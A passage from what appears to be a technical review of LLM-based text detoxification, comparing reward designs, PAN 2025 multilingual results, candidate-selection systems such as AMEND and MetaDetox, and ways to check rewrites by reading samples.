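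*Text Detoxification* used a BERT classifier for the reward and a RoBERTa classifier for STA, and the embedding models also differed between training and evaluation. The model therefore could not succeed just by exploiting the quirks of one classifier. But both evaluation measures are of the same kind as the reward, and probably miss some of the same errors. For instance, both similarity scores may barely change when a rewrite presents a hope as a fact.

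When the researchers raised *λ*, the weight on civility, from 5 to 7, STA stopped improving. They suggest that the reward classifier is too lenient to detect the remaining offence, in which case a larger weight cannot remove it.

The method may also depend on human rewrites through this classifier, which the researchers trained on "the training set" to separate toxic from non-toxic sentences. If that means both sides of the ParaDetox pairs, the second stage relies on thousands of human rewrites. The reward would then partly measure how much a sentence resembles the workers' writing, and the claim to need only 20% of the annotated data would apply only to the fine-tuning stage.

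*Text Detoxification* emphasises that its models outscored the human references, with J scores of 0.696 and 0.683 against 0.654. Llama beat the references on all four measures, but its lead in J comes almost entirely from similarity (0.824 against 0.773), which favours light edits. The BART detoxifier and Qwen with ordinary fine-tuning also outscored the references on this test, so the result is not evidence that reinforcement learning produces better rewrites than people do.

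Human ratings could settle much of this, but the preprint of *Text Detoxification* reports only automatic scores. A blind comparison of a few hundred rewrites from before and after GRPO would show whether readers notice the extra offence removal and whether the rewrites have become vaguer. In *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (2024), people assessed rewrites of whole arguments produced with different weightings of appropriateness and content preservation. That task is looser, because a rewrite may add or delete content, but the same kind of study could help choose *λ*.

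### Reward design in 2026

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the GRPO results by December 2026. Related work from that year mostly uses similar scores without training on them. Shao and colleagues, for example, choose among drafts by a weighted sum of civility and similarity.

*AMEND* objects to such sums in principle because a rewrite that changes the topic can still get a high total by being civil and fluent, as the remark about public transport did. Its system first rejects candidates that preserve too little meaning or read badly, then ranks the rest. The system applies this rule to finished candidates, but a developer could build it into a GRPO reward by giving zero reward to rewrites below a minimum similarity.

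Setting that minimum too high would have the same drawback as a strict similarity filter on training pairs. A reward for similarity can also make a model copy too much of its input. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) trains a model to rewrite sentences so that they become harder to translate. It shapes its similarity reward to avoid encouraging near-copies, and it also rewards grammatical text. Both ideas could be used in detoxification, where the unchanged sentence always has the highest similarity and where GRPO made Llama and Qwen less fluent on ParaDetox.

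## Results across fifteen languages and other kinds of text

Most of the results so far come from English sentences that resemble the training pairs. A developer may need a detoxifier for another language, for technical discussions or for text with disguised insults. The PAN 2025 competition is the largest test of detoxifiers across languages, and smaller studies cover the other two cases.

### The PAN 2025 competition

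Each team received 400 training pairs in each of nine languages: English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. Larger English and Russian collections were also available from earlier work. There were no training pairs for Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar or Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English). The test had 600 toxic sentences per language. According to CodaLab's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox 2025)* (2025), the test phase ran from 8 to 24 May 2025. The 2025 rankings are still the latest, because *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) does not list detoxification among that year's tasks.

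The six new languages are a fairer test of how well systems handle unfamiliar text, because teams had seen only 100 of the 600 test sentences beforehand. In the other nine, Dementieva and colleagues used the same 600 sentences for the development and test phases, with a public leaderboard in both, so teams could adjust their systems to the test sentences.

The table below compares two baselines with four competing systems. The mT0 baseline is the model that Rykov and colleagues built for the 2024 competition. For the GPT-4 baseline, the organisers prompted a 2023 version of the model with one instruction and no examples. GemDetox is the fine-tuned Gemma-3 model by Dang and D'Elia. MetaDetox prompts DeepSeek and selects among its rewrites, and HF_Detox prompts GPT-4o-mini. The organisers do not describe team adugeen's method.

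| System | Nine languages, metrics | Six languages, metrics | Nine languages, judge | Six languages, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.854 | 0.847 | 0.822 | 0.783 |
| GemDetox | 0.685 | 0.643 | 0.798 | 0.720 |
| MetaDetox | 0.685 | 0.609 | 0.812 | 0.691 |
| adugeen | 0.670 | 0.623 | 0.775 | 0.722 |
| mT0 baseline | 0.675 | 0.572 | 0.768 | 0.641 |
| HF_Detox | 0.636 | 0.578 | 0.768 | 0.718 |
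| GPT-4 baseline | 0.637 | 0.579 | 0.715 | 0.662 |
| Unchanged copy | 0.475 | 0.482 | 0.432 | 0.429 |

GemDetox scored 0.6852 on the automatic metrics in the nine languages and MetaDetox scored 0.6850, which is practically a tie. Only four teams beat the mT0 baseline, and two of them built on mT0 and improved on it by about 0.001. GemDetox had a clearer lead in the six new languages.

The LLM judge ranked MetaDetox first in the nine languages and adugeen first in the other six. GemDetox came second in both groups. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* lists the system as third because the paper counts the human references as an entry.

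### How well mT0 transfers to new languages

The mT0 baseline scored 0.675 on the nine languages it was trained on and 0.572 on the other six. The lack of training pairs explains only part of this drop, because GPT-4's score also fell, from 0.637 to 0.579, though it had no training pairs in either group. Unchanged copies of the input scored about the same in both groups, so the metrics were not simply harsher on the new sentences. The new languages, or the comments collected in them, seem to be harder to detoxify.

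mT0 also had an advantage in the nine languages. Rykov and colleagues had used the toxic sentences of the 2024 test set for preference training, and the 2025 organisers reused sentences from that competition. mT0 had therefore probably seen many of the test sentences, though not their human rewrites.

The averages hide large differences between the six languages:

| Language | Copy, metrics | mT0, metrics | GPT-4, metrics | GemDetox, metrics | mT0, judge | GPT-4, judge |
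|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.653 | 0.746 | 0.742 | 0.784 | 0.749 | 0.790 |
| French | 0.447 | 0.760 | 0.780 | 0.802 | 0.793 | 0.865 |
| Japanese | 0.440 | 0.582 | 0.637 | 0.674 | 0.711 | 0.779 |
| Tatar | 0.510 | 0.580 | 0.468 | 0.556 | 0.598 | 0.438 |
| Hebrew | 0.425 | 0.415 | 0.513 | 0.531 | 0.501 | 0.578 |
| Hinglish | 0.419 | 0.351 | 0.333 | 0.511 | 0.494 | 0.524 |

In French and Italian, mT0 did about as well as in the languages it was trained on. In Hebrew and Hinglish, it scored lower on the automatic metrics than the input text left unchanged. Dementieva and colleagues suggest that the Spanish training pairs helped with Italian because the two languages are closely related. Those pairs could have helped with French for the same reason.

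The organisers' automatic scores do not support their claim that GPT-4 clearly outperformed mT0 in every new language except Italian. The two models' averages differ by 0.007, and mT0 was ahead in Italian, Tatar and Hinglish. The judge, however, rates GPT-4 higher in every language except Tatar, where mT0 leads by 0.160.

A detoxifier can also be reused in other languages through translation. The organisers' back-translation baseline translated each sentence into English, detoxified it with the ParaDetox BART model and translated the result back. It averaged 0.342 in the six new languages, far below the score for leaving the sentences unchanged. De Ruvo and colleagues tried the same approach on their Italian data and scored 0.318, while Rykov and colleagues' mT0, working directly in Italian, scored 0.542.

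Translating the training pairs works much better than translating during rewriting, as GemDetox and the Tatar system Tatoxa show. Developers can filter out bad translations before training, but any translation mistake made during rewriting can end up in the text people read.

### How GemDetox works

Dang and D'Elia combined translated training data, fine-tuning and examples in the prompt. They built the system in these steps:

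1. They took the 3,600 human pairs and translated all of them into the six languages without pairs, which gave another 21,600.
2. They removed pairs with identical or nearly identical sentences, Hinglish pairs containing Hindi script, and pairs that failed a similarity check. The final collection, which also includes rewrites by their own model, had 17,795 pairs.
3. For each toxic sentence, they used LaBSE embeddings to find the three most similar toxic sentences in the same language. They put these into the prompt with their neutral rewrites, and a program marked any listed swear words in the input.
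4. They wrote a system message in each of the 15 languages. It tells the model to find the toxic words, work out the meaning of the sentence, rewrite it in neutral words and check the result.
5. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B with LoRA at a rank of 16, which trains about 65 million numbers, or 0.55% of the model's size.

The training had three phases of 1,000 updates, with eight examples per update. The first phase covered all 15 languages. The second used only the six languages without human pairs, at a quarter of the learning rate, to avoid damaging what the model had learned about the others. For the third, the model rewrote toxic sentences from another dataset, and the researchers trained it on the rewrites that passed their filter. The three phases took about three hours in total on one Nvidia A100 GPU.

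The paper reports J on the development data as the system grew:

| Version | Nine languages | Six languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B, no examples | 0.562 | 0.514 |
| Gemma 4B, with examples | 0.584 | 0.499 |
| Gemma 12B, with examples | 0.643 | 0.585 |
| Gemma 12B, with examples and the four steps | 0.650 | 0.592 |
| Next stage, with fine-tuning | 0.685 | 0.607 |
| Final stage, with more fine-tuning | 0.692 | 0.642 |

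Fine-tuning raised the prompted 12B model's score by 0.042 in the nine languages and 0.050 in the other six. Switching from the 4B model to the 12B one raised it more, by 0.059 and 0.086. The paper's abstract reports gains of 0.081 from the examples and 0.088 from the four-step instruction, but both are measured against the 4B model without examples, so they include the effect of the larger model. With model size fixed, the examples raised the score by 0.022 in one group and lowered it by 0.015 in the other, while the four-step instruction raised it by 0.007 in each.

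GemDetox's final score also depends on how it selects its output. It generates three candidates for each sentence and keeps the one with the highest J, which Dang and D'Elia calculated with the human reference. They do not explain how they had references for the test sentences, since the organisers released only the toxic sentences for the new languages. A detoxifier in ordinary use has no reference, so it would have to choose between candidates another way and would probably score lower.

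Dang and D'Elia read 150 rewrites per language to look for errors. About 30% of the Amharic rewrites were ungrammatical or meaningless. In Hinglish, 6.7% left some of the offence in place, typically when the original contained several toxic expressions. Two Spanish rewrites kept "vale pico", a vulgar South American phrase for "worthless". In French, the model replaced a sexual insult with "idiots", which is milder but still an insult. Because many of the Hebrew comments are political, some rewrites removed legitimate criticism and others kept implied hostility.

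They also found that the amount of text and data available in a language explained two thirds of the variation in GemDetox's scores. This is plausible, but the finding rests on 15 averages, and the languages also differ in where their comments came from and who rewrote them.

### Whether prompting alone is enough

In their competition report, Dementieva and colleagues note that mT0 scored well above the GPT-4 baseline in the nine languages. They conclude that detoxification needs either fine-tuning or advanced prompting, and that "prompting alone appears insufficient". But MetaDetox nearly tied for first place without fine-tuning, so the claim about prompting alone can only apply to simple prompts.

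*MetaDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Hosseinbeigi, Kelishami and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that prompts DeepSeek to find the toxic words, explain why they are toxic, and write mild, neutral and formal versions. The prompt includes 8 to 12 human pairs as examples, or 12 to 16 examples written by ChatGPT-4o for languages without human pairs. DeepSeek produces five candidates in each style, and a program picks the best one in each style using LaBSE similarity and the competition's toxicity classifier. The team then submitted all three styles to the competition's evaluation system and kept whichever scored highest for each sentence.

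Leaving out the reranking lowered J from 0.742 to 0.681 on 100 English sentences. The GPT-4 baseline scored 0.708 on the full English test, so without reranking the long prompt with its examples may have had no advantage over that baseline. The choice of examples also changed J by up to 0.05 in either direction, and the team kept the best of five sets for each language. Hosseinbeigi and colleagues call the model relatively robust to this choice, but a change of 0.05 is larger than the 0.029 gap between the first and eighth teams in the nine languages.

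Farid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) provide a better test of prompting alone in *HF_Detox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*. They prompted GPT-4o-mini with a fixed instruction and a few examples, and don't report selecting among candidate outputs. They wanted to fine-tune the model, but OpenAI's rules on harmful content prevented them from training it on toxic pairs.

HF_Detox did no better than the GPT-4 baseline on the automatic metrics. The judge rated it level with mT0 in the nine languages, at 0.768, and far above mT0 in the other six, at 0.718 compared with 0.641. The judge's scores are therefore much weaker evidence against simple prompting than the automatic metrics are.

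The choice between prompting and fine-tuning also depends on the language. The judge gave even the old GPT-4 baseline higher scores than mT0 in English (0.858 to 0.843) and Spanish (0.800 to 0.764). But mT0 led by a wide margin in Amharic (0.639 to 0.482) and by about 0.10 in Arabic and Hindi. In 2025, a plain prompt was a reasonable choice for English or Spanish, while Amharic, Arabic and Hindi needed either fine-tuning or a more elaborate system.

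### What Italian pairs added

When De Ruvo and colleagues fine-tuned Rykov and colleagues' mT0 on 240 Italian pairs, it kept more of the original but removed less offence. The table compares the fine-tuned model with other systems on 300 other sentences, using the older formula for J with ChrF measuring fluency.

| System | STA | SIM | ChrF | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT0, before Italian training | 0.770 | 0.900 | 0.765 | 0.542 |
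| mT0, after Italian training | 0.624 | 0.942 | 0.825 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.864 | 0.854 | 0.657 | 0.497 |
| Mistral-Nemo, prompted | 0.882 | 0.705 | 0.462 | 0.306 |
| Deletion of listed words | 0.740 | 0.899 | 0.799 | 0.534 |

Adaptation lowered J by 0.049, entirely because STA fell. The adapted model had learned to keep some of the writer's anger, as the annotators did, and its wording was closer to theirs than any other system's was. Someone who wants mild, neutral text may still prefer the original mT0.

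Deleting words that appear on a list did almost as well here as the best model, which suggests that many of these sentences need only small edits. This result is also a reason not to give much weight to the differences in J.

### What adaptation added in Tatar

Tatar was one of the hardest languages at PAN 2025. The best team on Tatar, jellyproll, scored 0.617 by combining mT0 with word replacement, while GemDetox scored 0.556. A year later, for Tatoxa, Alimova and colleagues first trained a model to translate the Russian pairs into Tatar. They kept a pair only if each translation had a LaBSE similarity of at least 0.7 to its Russian original.

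They also wrote rewrites for 701 new Tatar sentences. Testing on these as well as the competition's sentences changed the ranking of the general-purpose models considerably:

| System | J, PAN sentences | J, new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.825 | 0.854 |
| Tatoxa | 0.695 | 0.680 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.636 | 0.653 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.604 | 0.589 |
| mT0, multilingual detoxifier | 0.580 | 0.537 |
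| Deletion of listed words | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.562 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.539 | 0.642 |

Tatoxa scored 0.115 higher than the multilingual mT0 on the PAN sentences and 0.143 higher on the new ones. The study does not separate the effect of the translated pairs from that of candidate selection. Tatoxa's lead over the best prompted model was 0.059 on the PAN sentences but only 0.020 on the new ones. The prompted models did not use candidate selection and might match Tatoxa if they did. Stronger general-purpose models have also come out since the study.

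In a separate experiment, Alimova and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the multilingual model mT0, each on about 400 pairs from a single language, and tested them on the new Tatar sentences.

| Further training data | J in Tatar |
|---|---|
| Tatar | 0.560 |
| French | 0.557 |
| All the other languages together | 0.542 |
| Hinglish | 0.536 |
| Japanese | 0.529 |
| Russian | 0.490 |
| English | 0.479 |

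The researchers conclude that transfer from other languages falls well short of training on Tatar. The French result contradicts this, since it is only 0.003 below the result from training on Tatar. Transfer from Russian did badly, even though Tatar speakers borrow many Russian swear words.

Extra training often made the model worse. Without it, mT0 scored 0.535 to 0.537 on these sentences, depending on the language of the prompt. Compared with this baseline, only the Tatar, French and combined data raised the score, Hinglish made no difference, and the other twelve languages lowered it. The paper lists only English, Spanish and Russian as failing to beat the baseline, which does not match its own figures.

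French, Hinglish, Japanese and Hebrew all gave better results than any of the nine languages covered in mT0's earlier training. That training may explain the difference, because more pairs in a familiar language may add little and make the model less flexible. The annotators for the newer languages also followed the same instructions as the Tatar annotators, so their rewrites may be more alike.

When the researchers used larger English and Russian collections, the scores levelled off or fell after about 7,000 English or 5,000 Russian samples. Adding a large collection in a related language may therefore not help a developer who has a few hundred pairs in the target language, and it is worth testing the model before and after training on those pairs.

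### Comments on program code

Software developers often review each other's code in public, and some of their comments are rude. In *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews*, Anindya, Biswas and colleagues (2026) built ToxiShield, a browser extension that detects such comments and suggests civil versions. No human-written pairs of toxic and civil review comments existed, so the team had GPT-4o rewrite 10,120 toxic comments and trained smaller models on the rewrites.

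The best of these was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. It scored 95% for style accuracy and 97% for fluency, but 67% for content preservation. The paper reports a J of 84%, which matches the harmonic mean of the three scores. Multiplying them, as PAN does, gives about 62%. Other models trained on GPT rewrites had similarly low content scores.

Losing content is a particular problem in code review because comments usually ask for a specific change. Anindya and colleagues found that the model often handled complex technical context poorly. In one harmless comment, a reviewer suggested the name "is_disgusting_for" because the current name implied that an item is disgusted by the person picking it up. The system treated the comment as toxic because of the word "disgusting". A rewrite that changed that word would make the suggestion useless.

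Ten professional developers tried the extension for two weeks and generally liked it, especially its ease of use. Their answers show how well they accepted the tool, so they are only indirect evidence that its rewrites keep the technical content. A simple safeguard would be to mark names, code and error messages before rewriting and check afterwards that they are unchanged.

### Disguised insults

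People often misspell insults or break them up with symbols to get past moderation. Korean offers many ways to do this because its syllable blocks consist of separate letters. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected real examples from online reviews and turned them into rules in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*. The rules swap letters for similar sounds or shapes, use other scripts, rearrange syllables and spacing, or insert symbols and emojis. "H@te sp33ch" is an English equivalent of one type.

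The researchers selected 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral Korean sentences and made three disguised versions of each, combining two to four types of disguise. A model then had to turn a disguised toxic sentence into a neutral one with normal spelling. BERTScore measures similarity to the reference, and Perspective gives a toxicity score, for which lower is better.

| Model | BERTScore, five examples | BERTScore, fine-tuned | Toxicity, five examples | Toxicity, fine-tuned |
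|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.70 | 71.03 | 11.51 | 4.35 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 63.67 | 71.17 | 8.49 | 6.38 |
| Bllossom-8B | 66.11 | 70.92 | 13.29 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.78 | – | 7.35 | – |

Fine-tuning improved both scores for all three open models. GPT-4.1 with five examples stayed closer to the references than any of them, but left more toxicity. Results for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would also have been useful.

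Adding examples to the prompt slightly raised the toxicity of every model's output. Lee and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models often restored the normal spelling but kept the insult. A low toxicity score can therefore mean that a model failed to interpret the sentence and wrote something harmless instead.

Reading disguised text is hard for these models even when there is no offence to remove. On disguised neutral sentences, native speakers restored the original with a BERTScore of 95.6, while GPT-4.1 scored 87.2 and the fine-tuned Qwen 77.9. Training still helped with real disguises, as Qwen's score on 144 reviews from sites such as Agoda and Google Maps rose from 65.5 with five examples to 72.3 after fine-tuning.

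Disguised text also makes evaluation less reliable. Lee and colleagues tested the XLM-R toxicity classifier from PAN 2025 and found that its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 79 on normal Korean to 57 on disguised text. Training it on normally spelled Korean raised its score on normal text to 95 but lowered its score on disguised text to 54. After training on disguised text, it scored 96 on normal text and 90 on disguised text. A detoxifier could therefore get a good STA while leaving a disguised insult in place, and training the classifier on normally spelled text would not fix this.

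Wang and colleagues also list emojis, similar-sounding characters and offence that depends on a whole conversation among the hard cases in Chinese. Most detoxification data consists of single sentences, so models trained on it get no earlier messages as context.

### Implied offence

The evidence on implied offence is even more limited. PAN 2025 covered obscene and openly offensive wording but excluded sarcasm and coded hate, so a high score there does not guarantee that a system can handle either.

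The Hinglish sentences came from posts labelled either openly or covertly aggressive, and both mT0 and GPT-4 had their lowest automatic scores in that language. This is some indirect evidence that covert aggression is hard to detoxify, but the main difficulty may be that Hinglish mixes two languages.

Alimova and colleagues labelled 43% of the new Tatar sentences moderately toxic, a group with mainly implied or indirect offence, including racist undertones. mT0 scored lower on the new set than on the PAN sentences, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Chat each scored about 0.10 higher. This may be because general-purpose models are better at recognising offence that contains no swear words. However, DeepSeek did slightly worse on the new set, and the researchers do not report separate scores for the moderately toxic sentences. The two sets also differ in sentence length and in the spellings that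 the references allow.

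## Choosing, checking and using the rewrites

A detoxifier can write several versions of a sentence and keep the best one. Selecting among versions accounts for much of MetaDetox's score. It needs no further training and works with both prompted and fine-tuned models. But a poor selection rule can choose an inoffensive sentence with a different meaning over a faithful rewrite.

### How AMEND chooses

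*AMEND* prompts one language model in three ways. Under the first prompt, the model must make the smallest edit that removes the offensive words. Under the second, it must use firm but civil language that keeps the writer's position. Under the third, it may write a completely new sentence, as long as names, facts, negations and requests stay the same.

The same model then acts as three separate critics. One scores toxicity (*T*) and lists any toxic words that remain, another scores how much of the meaning survives (*S*), and the third scores fluency (*F*). The system rejects every candidate with an *S* below 0.72 or an *F* below 0.70, and ranks the others by a weighted sum:

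$$U = 0.55\,(1-T) + 0.30\,S + 0.15\,F$$

If every candidate fails, the system accepts none of them and records only the one that came closest to the two minimums, as a starting point for later repair. A developer therefore has to decide what to show the user. Telling the user that there is no good rewrite seems safer than showing the least bad one.

The final version, AMEND Lite, allows one repair. If the chosen rewrite still contains toxic words, the model receives a list of them and tries another small edit. The system accepts the new rewrite only if it meets both minimums and is either less toxic than the previous one or equally toxic with fewer toxic words.

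There is no upper limit on toxicity, so the system can output a close paraphrase of an inherently toxic text that meets both minimums but is still offensive. With a limit on *T*, a developer could send such texts to a person instead.

### A weighted sum and a minimum compared

For example, a complaint might read, "The damn pharmacy gave my mother the wrong pills, you useless clowns." The complaint and scores are invented, but *U* uses AMEND's weights.

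| Rewrite | T | S | F | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The pharmacy gave my mother the wrong pills, you useless clowns." | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| "The pharmacy gave my mother the wrong pills, and that is unacceptable." | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| "Pharmacies do important work for families." | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The remark about pharmacies has the highest weighted sum, even though it drops the complaint. Compared with the second rewrite, it scores 0.10 lower for meaning but 0.10 higher for civility and 0.015 higher for fluency, which puts it slightly ahead. When the minimums are applied, its *S* of 0.45 excludes it before ranking, and the second rewrite is chosen.

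Multiplying 1 − *T*, *S* and *F* would also give the right answer here, with 0.56 for the second rewrite and 0.45 for the third. But choosing the highest product always selects a rewrite, even when every candidate is bad, whereas setting a minimum makes it possible to reject them all.

The minimum works well only if the critic scores *S* accurately. If the critic had given the second rewrite an *S* of 0.71, the system would have chosen the first one, which still calls the staff "useless clowns". The system would also accept a rewrite that states a hope as a fact if the critic failed to detect the change.

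### AMEND's results

The paper reports two experiments, each on 100 ParaDetox sentences with three runs per sentence. Its version of J multiplies three simple measures: whether the rewrite avoids words on a list of offensive terms, how many words it shares with the human reference, and whether it passes some rules about spacing, punctuation and leftover gaps. These scores can't be compared with J scores reported elsewhere.

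| Method | Free of listed words | Word overlap with reference | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First 100 sentences* | | | |
| Smallest edit only | 0.587 | 0.778 | 0.462 |
| New sentence only | 0.697 | 0.728 | 0.514 |
| Firm but civil only | 0.753 | 0.710 | 0.539 |
| Best of the three, one round | 0.800 | 0.738 | 0.589 |
| Best of the three, up to three rounds | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.595 |
| *Second 100 sentences* | | | |
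| Best of the three, up to three rounds | 0.817 | 0.750 | 0.611 |
| AMEND Lite | 0.877 | 0.758 | 0.660 |

Choosing among the three kinds of rewrite raised J by 0.051 over the best single kind. The system chose the smallest edit 57% of the time, the firm but civil version 36% and the new sentence 7%. The paper attributes the gain to the variety of the prompts, but it includes no test of three drafts from the same prompt, so having more candidates may explain some of the gain.

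Further rounds added only 0.006, which could be chance. AMEND Lite scored higher than the multi-round version (0.660 to 0.611), mostly because it left fewer listed words in the text. Its repair step is meant to remove these words, and removing them directly raises the score.

None of this tests the minimums. The abstract calls the multi-round version "unconstrained", but that version applies the same minimums as AMEND Lite. The only support for the case against weighted sums is therefore the argument about off-topic rewrites. That argument is sound, but the paper doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

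The evidence is also limited because one compressed model with 4 billion parameters wrote and judged all the rewrites, no people rated them, and the scores are based on a word list and word overlap. The critics also make mistakes. In the first experiment, 24 of the 300 multi-round runs returned the sentence unedited because the system classified it as already safe, although every test sentence contained a word from a list of harmful terms.

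Speed may be a problem too. AMEND Lite took 38 seconds per sentence on an Apple computer, too long for someone waiting to post a comment. It also needed about 12 calls to the model per sentence when running on its own.

### Reading a sample before accepting a system

Anyone who has to approve a detoxifier should read some of its output, because several serious faults barely affect the scores. A reasonable procedure has four steps:

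1. Take about 200 random texts from the place where the system will run. Add a separate set of harmless texts, disguised insults and threats.
2. Before looking at each rewrite, note what the original claims, about whom, and how strongly.
3. Compare the rewrite with these notes and mark any faults. Have two people read the first 50 pairs and settle their disagreements.
4. Count each kind of fault separately, and compare the counts with limits set in advance.

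A sample of 200 gives only a rough estimate. If the readers find 10 reversed claims, the true rate is probably between 3% and 9%. If they find none, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

| Fault | Usual effect on the scores | When the scores miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover offence | STA falls | The insult is disguised or implied, or the claim itself is hateful |
| Reversed claim | SIM falls a little | Most of the words stay the same |
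| Lost claim | SIM falls and STA may rise | The rewrite stays on the same topic |
| Added advice | SIM falls a little | The addition is short and polite |
| Over-softening | STA rises and SIM may fall | An LLM judge accepts weaker wording as the same meaning |
| Refusal | SIM falls sharply | The evaluation leaves unanswered texts out of the average |

Some of these faults appear in Shao and colleagues' published examples from HSPD, their system for cleaning training data. One writer swears about how much foreigners anger them. The rewrite is "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on", which reverses the claim and adds a request. Another writer wants to stab the members of a Muslim family one by one, and the rewrite says "I just want to intervene harshly." A toxicity classifier could well accept both of these rewrites. A third rewrite replaces an antisemitic slur with "the Jews" but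 keeps the hateful claim that they have taken control.

Readers should also look for smaller changes that are easy to overlook in a fluent sentence. The Hebrew team whose work Dementieva and colleagues describe told its annotators to watch for imprecise synonyms, and its prompt included unsolicited advice among the examples of what to avoid.

Refusals are easier to find. Shao and colleagues searched their rewrites for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI", then read the matches. Every match was ordinary text, so counting matches without reading them would have given false alarms. The search can also miss refusals that use different phrases, so it helps to also read the rewrites with the lowest SIM.

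Low scores can be wrong too. El Attar and colleagues found near-zero scores for acceptable rewrites. Reading some of the worst-scoring outputs shows whether the rewrites are bad or the metric is wrong.

### Suggestions, automatic replacement and training data

How much a fault matters depends on who sees the rewrite before it takes effect. When a platform suggests a rewrite to the writer, the writer can reject it if it changes what they meant. The main risk is that writers accept suggestions without reading them closely. Showing the changed words next to the original and making the original easy to keep would help.

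Automatic replacement does not let the writer check the rewrite before it is posted. If the system reverses a claim, the post appears under the writer's name but states an opinion the writer does not hold. If it softens a threat, the person threatened may not realise the danger. A platform that replaces text automatically therefore needs a much lower rate of reversed claims than one that makes suggestions. It should also mark rewritten posts, keep the originals and send threats to a moderator.

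One bad rewrite among thousands does little harm in training data, but a model can learn a fault that is repeated. HSPD keeps the best of 18 drafts for each toxic text, giving equal weight to civility and similarity to the original. Fine-tuning GPT2-XL on 640 of these rewrites lowered its toxicity rate, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, from 0.54 to 0.18. The 0.42 in the paper's abstract is the rate for the best earlier detoxification methods.

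A smaller experiment shows which parts of HSPD matter most:

| How the training texts were rewritten | Toxicity rate of GPT2-XL | Similarity of rewrites to originals |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, one draft | 0.48 | 0.845 |
| Prompt only, best of three drafts | 0.48 | 0.866 |
| With suppression of toxic words, one draft | 0.26 | 0.847 |
| With suppression of toxic words, best of three drafts | 0.28 | 0.869 |

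Suppressing toxic words while the model writes accounts for most of the improvement. Selection mainly keeps the rewrites closer to the originals but slightly raises toxicity when combined with suppression.

The fully trained GPT2-XL scored almost as well as before on a general knowledge test (30.8%, down from 31.8%), but its writing became less varied, with about half as many different word pairs relative to text length. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that strong detoxification can make text more formulaic and weaken sarcasm and emotion. They relied mainly on automatic measures of quality, so it is unclear how often the training texts contained reversed claims like the one about foreigners.

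### How removing and rephrasing posts changes a discussion

Moderators who delete toxic posts also remove whatever else those posts say. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, measured this effect on 5 million political tweets from the United States. They turned each tweet into an embedding of 768 numbers, so that the whole discussion became a cloud of points, and compared the cloud before and after moderation. Their measure is the Bhattacharyya distance, which for two normally distributed clouds is:

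$$D = \frac{d^{\top} M^{-1} d}{8} + \frac{2\ln\det M - \ln\det\Sigma_1 - \ln\det\Sigma_2}{4}$$

Here the vector *d* is the difference between the centres of the two clouds, the matrices *Σ*<sub>1</sub> and *Σ*<sub>2</sub> describe how the clouds spread, and *M* is the average of the two matrices. The first term grows when the centre moves, and the second grows when the spread changes. The distance between identical clouds is 0.

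Habibi and colleagues removed all tweets with a toxicity score above 0.8, about 3% of the total. This changed the cloud about as much as deleting 4 of the discussion's 67 topics at random, although deleting the topics removed twice as many tweets. Removing the same number of tweets at random had almost no effect. About 96% of the change came from the cloud becoming narrower, so moderation mostly removed unusual posts. It affected insults against politicians most, but discussions of racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter also lost many posts.

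The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini rephrase every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.5. They instructed it to make minimal changes and keep the original content, style and tone. Average toxicity fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and replacing the tweets changed the cloud less than deleting them did. This advantage was small for the most toxic tweets, which often contained little besides insults, and larger when moderation included milder tweets.

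This is good evidence that rephrasing preserves more of a discussion's range than deletion does. It is weaker evidence that individual messages keep their meaning, because the measure compares whole clouds rather than each tweet with its rewrite. If one rewrite reversed a writer's opinion and another made the opposite change, the cloud could look much the same. The rewrites had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals, but Habibi and colleagues note that features common to most texts strongly shape such embeddings. Unrelated tweets may therefore also score quite high.

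The paper's examples are mixed. The rewrite of a tweet insulting the Mexican government keeps the criticism and most of the anger. But a tweet that calls the prophet Muhammad a rapist and murderer becomes a statement that he "has been described in various ways, including controversial ones," which drops the claim and keeps only the topic and the hashtags. A third tweet sarcastically thanks the Auschwitz museum for its "hospitality" to Jews. Its rewrite keeps the sarcasm but replaces an openly antisemitic curse with "I have strong feelings about this topic." The result is still hateful, but a word filter would be less likely to catch it.

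Habibi and colleagues also used statistical models to predict that rephrased tweets would get slightly more likes and retweets than the originals had received. Nobody posted the rewrites, so how real users would react is still unknown.

### The objection from free expression

El Attar and colleagues acknowledge that automatic detoxification might violate freedom of speech and that judgements of toxicity are partly subjective. They therefore propose offering writers suggestions for rephrasing instead of enforcing corrections. This meets most of the free-speech objection if writers can still post the original, but not if the platform hides or deletes posts when writers decline the suggestion, because they must then accept the platform's wording or go unheard.

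Habibi and colleagues also consider having the platform replace offensive text itself. They accept that users may find this "intrusive or manipulative", and that it costs more than deletion because somebody has to run the model and monitor its output. But they argue that deletion also restricts expression, and that rephrasing keeps at least part of the message. They don't recommend it for everything, since a platform may not want to keep defamation or direct threats in any form.

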